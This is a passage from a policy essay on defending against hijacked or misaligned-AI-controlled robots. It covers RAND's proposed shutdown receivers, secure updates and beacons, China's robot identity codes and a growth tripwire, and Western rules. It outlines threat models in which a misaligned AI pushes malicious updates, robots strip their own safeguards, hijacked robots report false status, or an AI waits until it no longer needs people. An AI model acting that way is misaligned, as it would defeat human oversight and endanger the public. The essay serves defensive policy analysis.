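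These demonstrations fall far short of a coordinated attack on a port. Most humanoids in 2026 have weak hands and short battery life, so an attacker could do more harm with cars and drones. But a better model might make the same humanoids much more capable, and their owners would probably install it themselves.

### RAND's three layers

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their safeguards in a pyramid. The bottom layer is safe design. A robot that malfunctions should move somewhere it can wait safely, such as the side of a road, and people should monitor the crucial points of any hazardous operation. The middle layer is security against hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is law, which includes manufacturer liability, compulsory standards and bans on the riskiest combinations of abilities.

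Under the proposed rules, for example, robots would accept software updates only while at rest and plugged into an authorised charging station. They would ignore all wireless signals except an encrypted channel for authorised human controllers and a few safety signals. One safety signal would keep them away from places such as refineries. Another would shut them down. A drone cannot simply stop in mid-air, so it would first have to avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then find somewhere to land. Each robot would also carry a beacon that broadcast its location and condition to people, other robots and authorised controllers nearby.

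Wired updates would stop a passing attacker with a radio, but not one who had taken over the manufacturer's update system. That attacker could reach each robot the next time it charged, which for many humanoids would be the same day. A misaligned AI that wrote the manufacturer's software could do the same. Manufacturers could limit the damage by updating a few robots first and waiting a week before updating the rest, though this would delay urgent fixes.

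Shutdown receivers involve a harder choice. Alt and colleagues point out that without a remote connection, stopping a fleet might mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and people's homes. A permanent connection gives hackers a way in and threatens the owners' privacy. Anyone who stole the shutdown codes could also disable every robot in a hospital at once. Alt and colleagues add that robots able to work on their own hardware might remove its built-in safeguards. A shutdown receiver should therefore be hard to remove without disabling the robot, and a beacon should run separately from the main computer so that a hijacked robot cannot falsely report that nothing is wrong.

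Vermeer and colleagues also suggest keeping AGI out of robot controllers and using narrower AI designed for navigation and specific tasks. AGI would not be allowed to write or install a controller without direct human authorisation. These limits would make a hijacked robot less useful to an attacker, but the industry is moving in the opposite direction, as companies want one general model that can do any job.

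A milder form of the same idea is to give each robot only the abilities it needs. A robot that never lifts anything doesn't need hands, and one with a small computer cannot run a large model. In RAND's comparison, a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Even a Roomba should be kept out of sensitive places such as the Oval Office.

One suggested ban would prohibit operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials with no human involvement, unless the benefits justified the extreme risk. Of all the suggested bans, it comes closest to addressing when AI could do without people, but it would not cover a factory where robots built more robots, since robots are not normally hazardous materials. Vermeer and colleagues also leave out robots that a hostile country itself builds and sends to war, so their proposals wouldn't restrain a military build-up abroad.

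They expect robots to do more good than harm in most settings, and find few if any restrictions that would cover the danger without hurting the economy. They note that malicious builders would ignore a ban, that honest ones might design robots that met its wording but defeated its purpose, and that there might be too many robots in use for inspectors to check enough of them. But they argue that designs and standards are still easy to change, and that it will probably be too late to start building the institutions once the technology arrives. They point to the American agencies that oversee aviation safety and security as imperfect models.

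### China's identity numbers

China is closest to counting its robots. In May 2026 a standards committee under the industry ministry launched a platform that gives each humanoid a 29-character code. Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026) explains that two characters show the country, four the manufacturer, six the model and seventeen the individual robot, and that anyone can scan a robot's code in the street with a phone. Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies had registered over 28,000 humanoids by June, probably well over half of those Chinese companies had made.

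The accompanying standard is currently a voluntary "group standard". It requires companies to register every humanoid sold or used in China. A repairer who replaces a key part must get permission, link the robot's code to the new part and test the robot again. Guangming Daily reports that compulsory standards are in preparation, along with standards for electronic fences that would keep robots out of certain areas. A separate draft guide, described in Xinhua's *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见* (2026), calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance.

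On 5 November 2026 the industry ministry published draft rules that would go further, with comments open until 5 December. The rules would cover every kind of robot, including industrial arms, according to IT Home's *工信部就机器人“身份证”暂行办法征求意见* (2026). The coding standard they cite is nominally voluntary, but the citation would make it binding in practice.

CFi's *工信部发文，事关机器人* (2026) reports that manufacturers would have to put a permanent code on each robot before it left the factory, file the code within 20 working days, and file the serial numbers of robots they had already sold. If the filings were honest, the ministry could know how many robots Chinese factories had made with a delay of about a month. In the timing example, a one-month reporting delay made the difference between an alarm that was just in time and one that was ten months late.

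The draft also contains a rule much like a tripwire. A manufacturer would request its codes in advance, and its requests for the year should not normally exceed 300% of its actual output the year before. To get more, it would have to submit evidence such as production figures. This would apply to any established company whose output doubles faster than about every seven and a half months. Humanoid shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to mid-2026, so the industry as a whole would already have exceeded the limit.

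This limit would measure growth, which matters more than the level when time is short, and the ministry would see a surge in requests before the robots were built. New manufacturers would have to support their requests with documents such as plans for factory capacity. But the ministry does not intend the limit to slow production. The draft lets companies apply for more codes so that normal production can continue, and the limit may exist mainly to stop them from hoarding codes. The ministry would need a different rule, with a different aim, to pause production.

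Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) says that the platform will help the government regulate more precisely. Foreign governments would depend on China to share its robot totals. They could roughly check those totals using the serial numbers on a sample of exported robots, as the Allies did with German tanks, provided that manufacturers numbered the robots in order.

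### Safety rules in Europe and the United States

European law treats robots mainly as products that must not hurt the people around them. According to Alt and colleagues, the EU's AI Act classes most advanced uses of robots as high-risk, which brings requirements for monitoring, human oversight and cybersecurity. They add that nobody yet has good technical ways to meet those requirements. The EU has separate rules for machinery, and a new version is due to apply from January 2027. Perlo and colleagues found that the overlap between the two sets of rules was confusing.

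Neither set of rules creates a register of individual robots. The AI Act provides for a public database of certain high-risk systems, but a company enters each type of system only once, so a robot model could go from a hundred copies to a million without a new entry.

Drone registration is the closest thing American law has to a count of robots. Owners must register most drones that weigh more than 250 grams, and those drones must broadcast their identity and position in flight, much as RAND's proposed beacon would. No equivalent national rules cover robots on the ground. The federal government has paid more attention to where robots come from than to how many there are, as in its 2025 investigation of imports.

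Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, European and British policy in September 2025 and concluded that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars did not cover the full range of risks. They recommended compulsory testing and certification, and clearer liability when a robot causes harm. Certification would at least give governments a list of robot models and a reason to examine their software. The only addition needed for a tripwire would be a requirement that manufacturers report how many of each model they had sold.

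### Who would act on the alarm

It is difficult for an AI to avoid a tripwire based on the number of robots by behaving well, which helps if a misaligned AI would wait until it no longer needed people. But people could ignore the tripwire much more easily. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment people might have written in 2020 to pause AI development if a system appeared deceptive, escaped containment in a toy test or showed some ability to act as an agent. The essay argues that all this has happened without a pause, and that developers should now act as if they had made the commitment.

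Since nobody had made that commitment, this is weak evidence about how companies treat commitments they have signed. But it shows how easily people get used to events that would once have alarmed them. By the time there are a million robots, many businesses will rely on them, and a million may no longer seem like a lot. Still, a count of robots is harder to dispute than a judgement about whether a model was being deceptive, provided the definition of a robot stays fixed.

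A more practical problem is where robots are made. Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids, so an alarm that only the United States had agreed to would cover few factories. The United States could refuse imports, but this would affect only the robots Americans use. The Chinese government has the most power over production, and would have the best data if its draft rules took effect, but it wants the industry to grow. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that the United States build up its own robot industry to counter Chinese dominance. That might reduce the danger from Chinese software in American homes, but it would add more factories for an agreement to cover and give the American government more to lose from a pause.

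The first country to pause loses ground to rivals that don't. If robots doubled every year, a rival that kept building during an 18-month pause would end up with nearly three times as many. A political scientist commenting on *Superintelligence 13* complained that people who discuss controlling AI write about what "we" should do, when politics always includes "them" too.

The usual answer is to make the alarm apply to both countries at once, as the proposed agreements on AI chips would. Each country would then need to trust the other's count. Robots are harder to verify than chips in one respect, because thousands of owners would hold them and many would move around. Makers of precision gears and magnets could help check the counts. If a country reported 500,000 new humanoids but bought enough gears for two million, it may have underreported.

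The risk of hijacking gives rival countries a reason to cooperate even if they cannot agree on a limit on robot numbers. The Chinese government has as much to fear as the American one from an attacker or a misaligned AI that takes over robots in its cities, and it will have many more robots. The two governments could agree on standards for secure updates and working shutdown receivers, which would not reduce the number of robots either country could build, although each would want proof that the other had no secret access to the shutdown codes.
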